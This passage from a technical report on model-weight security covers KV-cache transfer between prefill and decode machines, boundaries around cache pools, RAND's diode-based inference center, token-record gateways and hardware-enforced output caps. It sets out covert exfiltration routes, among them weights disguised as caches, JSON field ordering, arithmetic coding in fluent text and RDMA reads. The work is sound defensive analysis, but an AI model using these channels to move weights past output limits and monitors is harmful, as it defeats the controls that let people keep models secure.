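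The output cap is a further obstacle because internal data is much larger than text. If researchers record one set of values per layer, a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 produces 80 × 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a 1,000-token text. Sending out this data would use more than three days of RAND's allowance for a 3 TB model.

Researchers can do much of the analysis inside the enclave and send out only the result. If they need one two-byte score for each layer and token, the same 1,000 tokens produce 160 kB. This works well when they know what they are looking for, but early research often involves browsing the data to find out what to measure. They could do that on a less sensitive model outside the enclave and then submit a finished program for the protected one. But if the behavior they are studying appears only in the protected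 model, each step of the exploration would need its own tested and signed program.

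## Mooncake and the transfer of attention caches between inference machines

Large AI services often use two machines to answer one request, one to process the prompt (prefill) and one to generate the response (decode). The first machine sends the second its KV cache, which can be tens of gigabytes. A link fast enough for this could also carry a whole model's weights in seconds. A provider therefore can't limit each machine's output to the rate needed for text, and has to apply that limit to data leaving the whole group of machines that exchange caches.

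### Why services separate prefill and decode

Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU can calculate, while decode speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read memory, because each decode step reads the weights again. If both run on the same GPU, a long prompt from one user delays the answers being generated for others.

*DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with a model of 13 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, requiring 90 percent of requests to meet set limits on delay. A GPU that did both prefill and decode handled 1.6 requests a second, while one that did only prefill handled 5.6 and one that did only decode handled 10. Two GPUs for prefill and one for decode could therefore serve about 10 requests a second, or 3.3 per GPU, twice as many as a GPU that did both. The full DistServe system served up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems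 within the same delay limits.

The prefill and decode machines each need a complete copy of the weights, so a provider can't move prefill to less guarded machines outside the boundary, where a thief could steal the model.

### The size of the cache

During prefill, each layer of the model computes keys and values for every token. These are lists of numbers that the model uses to find and retrieve relevant earlier text. A layer has several key-value heads, each with its own key and value. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size of the cache as

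bytes per token = 2 × L × n × d × w

where L is the number of layers, n the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the number of values in each list (the head width) and w the bytes per number. The 2 accounts for having both a key and a value.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head width of 128. With two-byte numbers, each token adds 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes to the attention cache. A 100,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 52 GB. The model's 405 billion weights take 810 GB at the same precision, so the caches of 16 such prompts are about as large as the model.

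Some models have much smaller caches. For each token, the open model DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. It also stores a 64-number key that carries the token's position, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At two bytes per number, the cache for all 61 layers takes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure.

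Hybrid models shrink the cache further by using ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers keep a record whose size doesn't grow with the prompt. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a study from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, gives cache sizes for an internal hybrid model with a trillion weights. These sizes work out to about 180 MB per request plus 17 kB per token.

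| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Weights | Caches equal to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 328 kB | 33 GB | 140 GB | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 kB | 52 GB | 810 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kB | 7 GB | 671 GB | 95 |
| Moonshot AI's hybrid model | 17 kB, plus 180 MB | 1.9 GB | 1 TB | 530 |

The table assumes two bytes per weight for the Llama models and one for the others. With each token, even the hybrid model's cache grows by more than 4,000 times the 4 bytes the token takes up as text.

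### How Mooncake works

Moonshot AI runs its chatbot, Kimi, on a system called Mooncake. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the system ran on thousands of machines and processed more than 100 billion tokens a day. The system separates prefill from decode and combines the spare memory and solid-state drives of the GPU machines into a shared pool that can hold petabytes of caches. Any prefill machine can use this pool for prompt caching.

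A scheduler called Conductor chooses a prefill machine and a decode machine for each request. The prefill machine fetches any reusable part of the cache from the pool and computes the rest. It sends each layer's cache to the decode machine while it is still working on later layers. Once the decode machine has the whole cache, it starts generating the answer.

Each machine's network connections can carry a combined total of up to 3,200 gigabits, or 400 GB, a second. Qin and colleagues tested transfers of 40 GB, the size of the cache for a prompt of 128,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B. The transfers ran at 87 GB a second on a network with a capacity of 100 GB a second, and at 190 GB a second on one with the full 400 GB. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about nine seconds to transfer at the lower speed and about four at the higher.

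A much slower network would hurt the service. In simulations, the wait for the first token rose sharply when the network ran below 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) a second, which Mooncake recommends as the minimum. That is more than 150,000 times the 80 kB a second allowed to the capped server in the earlier example.

Moonshot AI says Mooncake let Kimi handle 115 percent more requests on one type of GPU machine and 107 percent more on another, compared with its earlier system based on vLLM. In a test with an hour of real conversations, the gain was 59 percent when the delay between tokens was limited to 300 milliseconds and 498 percent when it was limited to 100. The test used a 2024 version of vLLM, and vLLM has since adopted the split itself, so the advantage over current software is probably smaller.

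### Dynamo and practice in 2026

By 2026, separating the two stages had become "the standard architecture for large-scale LLM serving," according to *Prefill-as-a-Service*. DeepSeek also separates them in production. *ARK* (2026) names two industry-led systems built around the split, llm-d and NVIDIA's Dynamo.

Dynamo makes the design available to companies that don't want to build their own Mooncake. It assigns GPUs to each stage as demand changes, sends requests to machines that already hold a useful cache, and moves older caches to cheaper memory. According to NVIDIA's *KV Cache Transfer*, a library called NIXL transfers the caches by default. NVIDIA claims that Dynamo more than doubles throughput for Llama 70B and, in the best case, lets NVIDIA's largest systems serve 30 times as many DeepSeek-R1 requests.

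*RAPID-Serve* (2026) notes that the split can be counterproductive on one or a few machines, especially with small models or long answers.

AI agents add to the traffic because they call the model many times in one session. Mooncake and DeepSeek send the full cache to a decode machine at every turn, according to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026). In the five-call agent task described earlier, the model reads about 108,000 tokens in total and writes 6 kB of text. If the model were Llama 3.1 405B on a system like Mooncake, about 56 GB of caches would move between machines.

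Keeping a session on the same decode machine avoids many of these transfers. In the study's simulation, however, the machine no longer held the cache in memory for 7.6 percent of turns.

### Drawing the boundary around the pool

If a provider capped a prefill machine at 80 kB a second, sending the cache of one 100,000-token prompt from Llama 3.1 405B would take seven and a half days. That cache is also larger than RAND's example yearly limit, which would be 40.5 GB for this model.

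A provider could instead let each machine send only as many bytes as its caches should contain. *ARK* points out that the size and destination of each transfer are fixed as soon as prefill finishes, so a switch could in principle check them. But a thief could replace the contents of a cache with pieces of the weights without changing its size. With Llama 3.1 405B, 16 such replacements would be enough to send the whole model.

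The practical solution is to put one boundary around the prefill machines, the decode machines and the cache pool. The machines can exchange data at full speed inside the boundary, and the output cap applies to what leaves it. Only the decode machines need a route out, because the prefill machines can pass them the first token along with the cache. In the configuration that *Prefill-as-a-Service* found most efficient, decode used five of the 12 groups of GPUs. The other seven would need no outward connection for answers.

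The scheduler doesn't need the weights, but it may still belong inside the boundary. Suppose the machines send it a 32-byte label for every new 256-token piece of cache. A 100,000-token prompt then produces about 390 labels, or 12.5 kB. If the scheduler were outside, these labels would use more of the output budget than many answers do.

A single boundary can work even for a fairly large service. In the samples of Kimi's traffic that Qin and colleagues published, the average conversation request had 12,035 input tokens and 343 output tokens, and the average agent request had 8,596 input tokens and 182 output tokens. Output was only 2 to 3 percent of the total, less than the 5 to 10 percent estimated earlier for commercial services. If the 100 billion tokens a day divided in the same way, Kimi sent out 8 to 11 GB of text a day. With output capped at that level, stealing a 1 TB model would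 take three to four months. The samples cover only an hour each, and Kimi's traffic has probably grown since.

If a boundary encloses many machines, an attacker who breaks into one can use the fast links to reach many others. Smaller pools, each with its own boundary, would limit this but allow less cache reuse. In Mooncake's samples, one machine with about 1 TB of cache memory achieved less than half the possible reuse in most cases, while combining the memory of at least 20 machines achieved nearly all of it. Judging by these samples, a provider could divide thousands of machines into much smaller pools and keep most of the benefit, although busier services might need larger ones.

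Even if prefill and decode ran on the same machine, it wouldn't be possible to cap each machine's output for the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, but each machine in Mooncake's test cluster has only 640 GB of GPU memory (eight GPUs with 80 GB each), so at least two machines would have to share the model and exchange intermediate results.

DeepSeek-V3 needs even more communication because its operators spread its experts, the parts that a mixture-of-experts model uses selectively, over many devices. Zhao and colleagues calculate that sending each token to nine experts in every layer creates about 189 kB of traffic per layer, or 11.5 MB per token over 61 layers. Some of those experts may be on the same machine, but traffic to the others has to cross the network.

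### Caches on shared storage

The boundary is easy to draw around Mooncake's pool because the pool uses the GPU machines' own memory and drives. Other systems use separate storage. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) lists several, including InfiniStore, which stores caches across a network, and designs that connect machines to shared memory through CXL, a high-speed link for processors and memory.

If a machine outside the boundary can read the cache storage, a thief can get around the output cap. The thief stores pieces of the weights there as if they were caches, and an accomplice reads them from the outside machine. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 GB, would take up less than 0.1 percent of a petabyte pool. Caches are long lists of numbers that people don't read, so encrypted weights would be hard to spot among them.

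The provider therefore has to dedicate the cache storage to machines inside the boundary and prevent outside backup systems from copying it. It also has to erase or destroy old drives before they leave the building. The same precautions apply to shared CXL memory. A meter on the Ethernet network would miss data that moves through this memory, because machines reach it over a different connection.

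### Transfer between data centers

Caches used to be too large to send between data centers. *Prefill-as-a-Service* estimates that 512 GPUs doing prefill for MiniMax-M2.5, a model with ordinary attention in every layer, would need to send 3.8 terabits a second. For Ring-2.5-1T, a hybrid model, the figure is about 170 gigabits a second.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes doing long prefills in one cluster and sending the caches to another over ordinary Ethernet. Its example uses Moonshot AI's trillion-weight hybrid model and a link of about 100 gigabits a second. The cache traffic, calculated from measured processing times, would average 13 gigabits a second, or about 13 percent of the link's capacity.

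This rate is modest by networking standards but far too high for an output cap. It comes to 140 TB a day, or 140 times the size of the model at one byte per weight. A thief could send out the model in about ten minutes at the average rate, or in 80 seconds using the whole link.

Both clusters already hold the weights, so a thief gains nothing by moving them from one to the other if the two are equally well guarded. But the thief could divert the data in transit, or someone could tap the cable. Encryption devices that connect only to each other could address both risks, but the draft SL5 standard does not yet allow such a link between enclaves.

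The loss of throughput from forbidding cache transfers seems bearable. With transfers, the study calculated 54 percent more throughput than a single cluster with the same number of GPUs, but part of that gain came from more expensive chips. At equal cost, the gain was about 15 percent.

### Networks that bypass the host's controls

Most of these systems move caches by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data from one machine's memory to another's without involving the operating system in each transfer. *SmartGen* (2026) notes that Mooncake's clusters can use "one-sided" reads and writes, in which one machine accesses another's memory without involving the other's software. In *NIXL for KV Cache in Disaggregated Serving*, nsd9696 explains that the data can also go directly from GPU to GPU without passing through either machine's CPU.

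RDMA traffic would bypass an ordinary firewall on the host. Programs must register a region of memory before a network card can access it, but an attacker who controls the host can register the region that contains the weights. If a machine outside the boundary could reach the RDMA network, it could then read the weights of Llama 3.1 405B through a single 400-gigabit card in about 16 seconds.

The safest arrangement is to keep the cache network physically separate, with no cable to any machine outside the boundary. Answers would leave over a second, capped network. Using a different protocol isn't enough to separate the two networks, because Mooncake runs RDMA over Ethernet and ordinary routers can forward its packets. Smart network cards may also be able to enforce the separation.

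A feature meant to make transfers more reliable could undermine this design. *Disaggregated Architecture for LLM Inference*, Zhang's slides from July 2026, describes a new version of Mooncake's transfer software that switches to TCP if the RDMA network fails. If the capped network were the only TCP route available, caches of several gigabytes would queue for it and block customers' answers. Engineers might be tempted to raise the cap to restore service. A provider should instead build a second internal network, or let requests fail until the RDMA network works again.

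### Loading weights from other machines

Moonshot AI's transfer software also lets a new inference machine copy the weights from a neighbor instead of reading them from slow storage. Zhang lists weight loading among the software's uses, along with a program that updates the weights on running inference machines. Transfers the size of a complete model are therefore normal inside the boundary, and an alarm for large flows would go off at every update. The provider can check who requested the copy and which machine receives it, but both checks have to run where a compromised host can't change them.

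Every machine that supplies weights also has to be inside a boundary. This includes the storage server with the master copy and, if the company updates a model during reinforcement learning, the training machines that send out each new version.

Copying a new model between neighboring machines can reduce traffic across the boundary, because only one machine has to receive it from outside. At the rate of TCP confirmations assumed earlier, receiving 810 GB still generates about 11 GB of outgoing traffic, more than a quarter of what RAND's example limit would allow this model in a year. Larger packets would reduce the number of confirmations, and staff could avoid them by carrying the weights in on an encrypted drive.

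## RAND's secure inference data center and gateways that rebuild every response

Machines inside a boundary can safely exchange caches and weights at full speed only if the links leading out are few and tightly restricted. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a type of data center designed around such links. It would meet Security Level 5, the same level as the draft standard, but would only run inference, with no training or research.

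### Zones and one-way links

RAND would divide the center into strictly separate zones, so that breaking into one does not give an attacker control of the rest. The design relies on data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software can reverse the flow, even if an attacker controls both machines.

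*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a terminal that takes in data and sends nothing back, using either certified diodes or receive-only broadcast equipment. The terminal runs the model itself, so no answer has to cross a network. This design doesn't suit a secret model, because every terminal would hold a copy of the weights. A data center has to send answers out, so it needs a second diode pointing the other way. *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from Everfox, which sells such equipment, likewise calls for separate import and export flows, each with hardware that enforces its direction.

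RAND also wants formal verification of the protocols that zones use to communicate. Engineers write down a property, such as "every outgoing message matches the permitted format", and prove mathematically that the design has it. Testing can't give the same assurance, because even a 35-byte message has 2²⁸⁰ possible values, far more than any computer could try. However, a proof covers only the property the engineers wrote down, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as they described.

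RAND favors minimal components built for a single purpose, partly because proofs are easier for small systems. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides that Comer presented as a RAND researcher, describes how to design such a system. Planners first identify the losses that an AI data center must avoid. They then list each step in the center's work, aggressively remove unnecessary steps and features, and define what each remaining controller must and must not do. Comer and Young see "limited upside" in the usual method of adding controls to general-purpose equipment. RAND uses that method for Security Level 3, where its controls address 31 attack methods it considers highly feasible.

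### A prompt's path through the center

Suppose a center has an intake server and a release server outside the boundary, and an inference zone and a gateway inside it. A request could then take this path:

1. The intake server receives a prompt, checks who sent it, gives it a request number and converts the text into tokens.
2. The intake server sends the request number, the tokens and the maximum length of the answer through a diode to the inference zone. It sends the number and the maximum length to the gateway through another diode.
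3. A host in the inference zone runs the model and passes the new tokens to the gateway over a one-way link.
4. The gateway checks the tokens against the request, writes a new message and sends it out through a third diode.
5. The release server converts the tokens into text, looks up who made the request and delivers the answer.

Anthropic describes a similar division of work in its research on confidential inference. An API server turns text into tokens, and only the inference server that generates the answer receives the weights.

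The inward diodes also save output because they have no return path for TCP's acknowledgments. The intake server therefore gets no confirmation that a packet arrived, but it can send everything twice because incoming data has no cap. Sending the answers twice would use up limited output, so the gateway would do better to add a small amount of error-correction data to them.

The outward diode prevents anyone from sending data in through the exit, but it wouldn't stop stolen weights from going out. The center therefore still needs an output cap and a gateway that restricts what the host can send.

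### Limits, uses and proven technology

RAND says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the center unsuitable for general use. Comer and Young chose similar restrictions for a data center that must withstand attacks by a state: fixed software without networking, restricted physical inputs and minimal staff on site. They also chose a service that tolerates delays and interruptions.

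Fixed software gives an attacker fewer chances to introduce a malicious update, but flaws take longer to repair. A cap is easier to set if users can tolerate delays. The data center in the earlier example could then queue answers and set its cap close to its average output of 3 TB a day, instead of the 4.5 TB it needed for busy hours.

RAND recommends the center for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. National security work could fit under a very low output cap. RAND's example limit for its fourth level, about 410 MB a day for a 3 TB model, would let 2,000 analysts each receive 50,000 tokens of text a day. Emergency response is harder to fit under a cap, because demand may jump without warning and a rescue team can't wait in a queue. A center for emergencies would need spare output capacity and a reliable connection, even if its normal traffic were tiny.

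According to RAND, companies could build such centers today with proven technologies. This is believable for the individual components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) already listed data diodes and content filters among the common technologies for moving data between networks of different sensitivity. It also listed transferring fixed-format messages between government and military systems as a typical use, which closely resembles sending out tokens in a fixed format.

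The complete center is less proven, and RAND's next step is to design it in detail and build prototypes. Formal proofs are much more practical for a small gateway than for the large amount of software that runs a model on GPUs. A builder would probably have to leave most of the GPU software unverified and rely on the verified parts around it.

### How a protocol break works

A gateway can also be useful in an ordinary data center. It performs a protocol break, which the vendor Sasa Software defines as ending a network protocol at the boundary and restarting it on the other side. A router instead forwards most of each packet as the host sent it.

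File security products use the same idea for incoming documents. Everfox's software, for example, extracts a description of a PDF file, discards the original and builds a new file from the description to keep out hidden malware. An inference gateway applies the idea to outgoing responses to remove hidden data.

Many services stream an answer as a series of events in JSON, a text format for structured data. Suppose one event looks like this:

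```
data: {"id":"resp-7f3a91c2","object":"answer.chunk","created":1791331200,"model":"example-large","choices":[{"index":0,"delta":{"content":" Paris"},"finish_reason":null}]}
```

The only new information for the user is the word "Paris". A gateway could require the host to send a fixed record instead, with room for ten tokens:

| Field | Size | What the gateway accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4 bytes | The number of an open request |
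| Token numbers | 10 × 3 bytes | Numbers from 0 to 127,999, or a reserved number for an empty place |
| Finish reason | 1 byte | 0 (more to come), 1 (finished), 2 (maximum length reached) or 3 (stopped by a safety filter) |

Every record is 35 bytes long. The gateway reads the three fields, rejects the record if any value is not allowed, and writes the accepted values into a new message. It also counts the tokens for each request and closes the request once the answer reaches its maximum length.

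Such a record cannot hold free-form headers. An ordinary web response may include headers with almost any name and content, and much software accepts several kilobytes of them. A thief who added 8 kB of headers to a 500-token answer would send out four times as much data in the headers as in the answer, and most customers would never look at the headers.

The record also has no destination address. The release server uses the request number to look up the customer, so a compromised host can't send data directly to a computer of its choice. The host can still send data to an accomplice who has an account by putting it in responses to the accomplice's requests.

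Checking the values also matters because three bytes can represent almost 16.8 million numbers, but the model's vocabulary uses only 128,000 of them. Without the check, a thief could put 24 bits of stolen data in each three-byte number instead of about 17, although the release server could not convert most of the resulting numbers into words.

Rebuilding the message removes choices that don't affect its meaning but could carry stolen data. The JSON event has five top-level fields, which the host can write in 120 different orders. Each order could stand for a different piece of data, giving almost seven bits per event. At 20,000 events a second, a thief could send 17 kB a second without changing any customer's answer, and extract a copy one-tenth the size of a 3 TB model in less than seven months. Extra spaces between JSON fields and packet header values that receiving programs ignore could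 also carry data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) calls these choices "steganographic degrees of freedom", after steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. It proposes a Secure Gateway Device that would remove them from the traffic leaving an AI cluster. The device would also capture traffic through network taps so that parties who need to trust the result could verify it later.

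The order of the records can also carry data. With 400 requests open at once, choosing which one to serve next can convey almost nine bits. The gateway can remove this choice by collecting records for a fifth of a second and sending them in numerical order. Releasing them at fixed times also makes it harder to signal through small delays.

### The cost of ordinary streaming

The JSON event above is 173 bytes long, including two line breaks at the end, and carries six bytes of text. With an average token of four bytes, it would be 171 bytes long. If each event travels in its own packet, HTTP adds about 6 bytes, encryption 22, TCP/IP headers 40 and Ethernet 18. The total is about 257 bytes per token, 64 times the size of the text.

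If the output cap counts every byte on the link, the provider would have to raise it to 5.1 MB a second to stream the example server's 80 kB of text a second in this format. An attacker who could use the whole link would then need a week, instead of 14 months, to send out a 3 TB model.

Most of the saving comes from sending several tokens together, because a JSON event with ten tokens has almost the same overhead as an event with one. At 50 tokens a second for each user, the text would appear ten tokens at a time, every fifth of a second.

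Replacing JSON with the 35-byte record removes much of the remaining overhead. A record sent alone would still take up 64 bytes, the smallest size Ethernet allows, and the gateway would have to pad it with zeros. But forty records, each for a different request, fit into one 1,418-byte packet.

| Format | Bytes per token | Cap for one server | Minimum transfer time, 3 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON event for every token | 257 | 5.1 MB/s | 7 days |
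| JSON event for every ten tokens | 29 | 586 kB/s | 2 months |
| One 35-byte record per packet | 6.4 | 128 kB/s | 9 months |
| Forty 35-byte records per packet | 3.5 | 71 kB/s | 16 months |

The last format is smaller than plain text because a three-byte number replaces an average of four bytes of text. Packing each token number into 17 bits would reduce the total to about 2.7 bytes per token and lengthen the minimum transfer time to 21 months. The parser would be slightly more complicated because fields would then start in the middle of bytes. None of these figures includes repair data for a diode.

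Customers wouldn't have to change their software, because the release server can turn the records back into ordinary JSON events and encrypt them for the internet. The extra bytes don't count toward the output cap because they are added outside the boundary.

### Allowing only certain ports or protocols

A firewall that permits only certain traffic is much easier to install than a gateway, but it protects less against theft. Network software uses port numbers to direct data to the right program, and encrypted web traffic normally goes to port 443. If a firewall blocks every other port, an attacker can't use a remote-login or file-sharing program in the usual way, but any program can still send data to port 443.

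The firewall can also check that the traffic is HTTPS, the protocol for encrypted web pages. This doesn't help much because HTTPS can carry files of any size, and the encryption hides their contents. Restricting where the traffic can go is more effective, although an accomplice may have an account at an approved address.

| Rule | What the rule blocks | What a thief can still send |
|---|---|---|
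| Port 443 only | Programs that use other ports | Any data to any address |
| HTTPS only | Other protocols on port 443 | Any file inside an encrypted connection |
| HTTPS to approved addresses only | Direct connections to the thief's computer | Any file to an approved address |
| Gateway with the fixed record | Everything except the three permitted fields | Data disguised as token numbers |

The gateway forces a thief to split the weights across many answers, each with a maximum length, whereas the first three rules alone would let the thief send them as one large file.

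A provider still needs a firewall or separate cabling to ensure that the host can reach only the gateway, because a gateway on the customer link does not filter traffic on a second cable that staff use to maintain the machines. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that weights could also leave over management networks or covert channels. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) makes a similar point about network taps, which must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective.

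Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against expecting one device to protect the connections between networks. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes that protection as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organization's data flows. For an inference service, that means tracing every route out of the hosts that hold the model weights before designing the gateway.

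### Well-formed lies and encrypted answers

A gateway can check that every token number is valid, but it can't verify that the model chose those tokens. A compromised host could use arithmetic coding to turn encrypted weights into fluent text, as described earlier, and the text would pass. At about 17 bits per token, the example server could send 42.5 kB of stolen data a second even if the gateway worked as designed. Stealing a 3 TB model would take about 27 months, or less than three months if the model were a tenth of that size.

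A thief can also hide a little data in real answers by choosing between words to which the model assigns almost equal probability. Checking that the bytes sent match the tokens generated would reveal any extra bytes, but this method adds none. To detect it, the provider would have to run the model again and examine the choice of tokens.

The gateway also can't recognize a false answer, because "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is unsafe" are equally valid token sequences. This matters because RAND's design is meant to protect the integrity of inference data as well as its confidentiality. An attacker who can't get the weights out might still do serious harm by misleading the people who rely on the model.

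Private inference can prevent a gateway from checking responses. The user's prompt travels in encrypted form to a protected machine, and only the code running inside that machine can read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. If the protected machine also encrypts the answer for the user, a gateway outside it receives only random-looking bytes, so it can't check token numbers or distinguish an encrypted answer from encrypted weights.

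The provider could let the gateway read the answer, check it and then encrypt it for the user. Users would then have to trust the gateway's code as well as the code that runs the model. The gateway could sign a certificate showing which code it runs, as Miller describes for the protected machine. But letting the gateway read private text would give attackers another place where they might steal it.

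### When the attacker targets the gateway

The gateway has to read data written by a host that an attacker may control. If the gateway's parser has a flaw, a crafted message could let the attacker take over the gateway too. Everfox cites this danger as an argument against products that merely inspect files, but it also applies to programs that extract a description from a file, because they too have to read the file and can have flaws.

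A simple format reduces the risk. A JSON parser must handle text of any length, nested fields and several ways of writing the same character. A parser for the 35-byte record only reads a fixed number of bytes and checks a few numbers against fixed limits, so engineers could realistically prove that it handles every possible record correctly.

They could also build the check in hardware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a product that converts files in software and verifies the result with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after its manufacture. The product also uses one-way filters that remove the packet headers and build new ones. For an inference service, software on the host could do the complicated work of preparing the records, and an FPGA in the gateway could check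 them. The FPGA's configuration would then need protection, because anyone who could replace it could remove the checks.

If the output cap sits in separate hardware beyond the gateway, it still limits how fast an attacker who compromises the gateway can send data out. The attacker could fill the outgoing packets with arbitrary data, including the space reserved for request numbers and headers. With the compact format, this would shorten the minimum transfer time for the 3 TB model from 27 months to 16. With a cap high enough for one JSON event per token, the minimum would fall to a week.

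## Enforcing the cap in network hardware that the host cannot control

An attacker who controls the inference host can switch off an output cap set in its operating system, so the provider has to enforce the cap elsewhere. The provider can use a hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines), a network card with its own processor, a switch, an appliance at the boundary, or a link too slow to carry more than the cap allows.

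### Why a limit inside the host fails

Linux can cap a machine's outgoing traffic rate, but anyone with administrator rights can remove the cap with a single command. If the provider disabled that command, an attacker with those rights could still load a modified kernel or send data by RDMA, which bypasses the kernel's network software.

The host's own traffic counts are just as unreliable. On Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, a network driver gives each customer's machine a count of the packets that exceeded its outbound allowance. According to AWS, customers can install an agent on the machine to forward this count to a monitoring service, but an attacker who controlled the machine could forward a false count of zero.

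### Other places to set the limit

| Place | Who can reconfigure it | What it can measure | What the provider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Administrators of the virtualization software | Each virtual machine's traffic, if it passes through the hypervisor | The hypervisor and the processor it shares with the attacker |
| Separately managed network card | Whoever manages the card or signs its firmware | All traffic through that card, by destination | The card's firmware and its connection to the host |
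| Rack switch | Network engineers | Traffic from every host in the rack, by port and address | The switch software and its management network |
| Boundary appliance | A small security team, if the provider restricts access | The total leaving all hosts | The appliance, and the absence of any other way out |
| Physically slow link | Someone who replaces equipment on site | Nothing, since it only limits speed | The wiring and the hardware at the far end |

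The hypervisor is the weakest place to enforce the cap. It runs on the same processor as the attacker's code, and on many modern servers network traffic doesn't pass through it. It also doesn't meet the draft SL5 standard, which calls for a hardware limit.

A card or switch can apply different limits to different destinations, so hosts can still exchange attention caches at full speed. A boundary appliance doesn't need separate limits, because it counts only traffic that leaves the group of hosts.

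A slow link is the hardest option to tamper with remotely. An old Ethernet standard runs at 10 megabits, or 1.25 MB, a second. If the equipment at the far end supports nothing faster, the host can't negotiate a higher speed. Sending a 3 TB model over such a link would take 28 days. Ignoring protocol overhead, the link could carry the text of about 15 of the illustrative servers. But links come in only a few speeds, so a provider that needs a lower or more precise cap has to add a limiter, such as the metered cable that Rinberg suggested.

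### AWS Nitro Cards

AWS moves networking off its servers' main processors and onto Nitro Cards, which are small computers with their own chips and firmware. The cards usually sit inside the server's case and connect to it over PCIe, the standard link for expansion cards. All traffic between a customer's machine and the outside world passes through them, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The hypervisor has no networking software, and customer data moves directly between the virtual machine and the card.

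A customer can rent a whole AWS server without a hypervisor and so control everything on its main processors. A separate security chip prevents those processors from changing the firmware. The main card, called the Nitro Controller, checks its own software at startup, and AWS removes the server from service if the check finds a change. AWS can update the cards while customers' programs are running, but only with cryptographically signed software.

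The cards also make some attacks easier to notice. In normal operation, the Nitro Controller never opens a connection on the management network. It waits for other systems to connect, whether to send commands or to collect metrics. AWS's *Passive communications design* says that any attempt by the controller to start a connection would signal a bug or a break-in and should trigger an alarm.

In the last quarter of 2022, the security company NCC Group carried out a design review of Nitro, commissioned by AWS (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). Liguori reports in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. Those claims are mostly about AWS's own staff, for example that no employee can log in to a host. They don't cover whether an attacker on the host could take over the card or send more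 data than a limit allows.

AWS has also proved mathematically that the Nitro Controller handles any message from the management network without memory errors. But an attacker on the host would reach the card over PCIe, not the management network. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a newer proof that part of the hypervisor keeps virtual machines from reading each other's data. The proof applies to servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. It doesn't cover a limit on outgoing traffic.

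### NVIDIA BlueField

A company that runs its own servers can buy a similar card. NVIDIA's BlueField has Arm processor cores that run their own operating system. In "DPU mode", all traffic to and from the host passes through a virtual switch that those cores control, and the company could set the cap there.

DPU mode alone isn't enough, because the host's administrator can still change the card's settings. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* gives a host command that switches the card to "NIC mode", where it behaves like an ordinary network card. In this mode, BlueField-3 doesn't start its Arm operating system, so a limiter running on it would stop working after the next reset. NVIDIA ships one version of BlueField, the SuperNIC, in NIC mode by default.

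To keep an attacker on the host away from these settings, the provider has to turn on "zero-trust mode". This mode blocks the host's access to the card's management functions, including firmware changes. Administrators then manage the card only through its Arm cores or a separate management controller.

Flaws in the card could still let an attacker through. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23256* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw that let someone with local access change BlueField's configuration, and rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. Debian's *CVE-2025-23299* describes a second flaw that could let someone with high privileges, such as an attacker who has taken over the host, run code through the management interface of BlueField or NVIDIA's ConnectX cards.

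Two flaws published in July 2026 each have a severity score of 9.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes one that could let a local user run code on the card if that user can reach a virtual function, an interface through which virtual machines send ordinary traffic. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports that the other could let a virtual machine user with few privileges run code through BlueField-3's Virtio-Net software. NVIDIA found the second flaw itself, released a fix and knew of no attacks that exploited it.

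These flaws show that an attacker can reach a card inside the server. A second limit in a switch or appliance would still hold if the card failed. The flaws don't show that BlueField is less secure than Nitro, because NVIDIA has to publish flaws so that its customers can install fixes, whereas AWS doesn't have to, since it can update its own cards.

### The token-bucket algorithm

The token bucket described earlier has a refill rate r and a burst size b. The limiter keeps track of p, the number of one-byte permits available. When a packet of s bytes arrives, it takes these steps:

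1. It adds the permits earned in the time Δt since the last update: p = min(b, p + r × Δt).
2. If s is no larger than p, it sends the packet and subtracts s from p.
3. If s is larger than p, the packet waits or the limiter drops it.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so to stay within a daily ceiling D, the provider chooses a burst size and sets

r = (D − b) / 86,400

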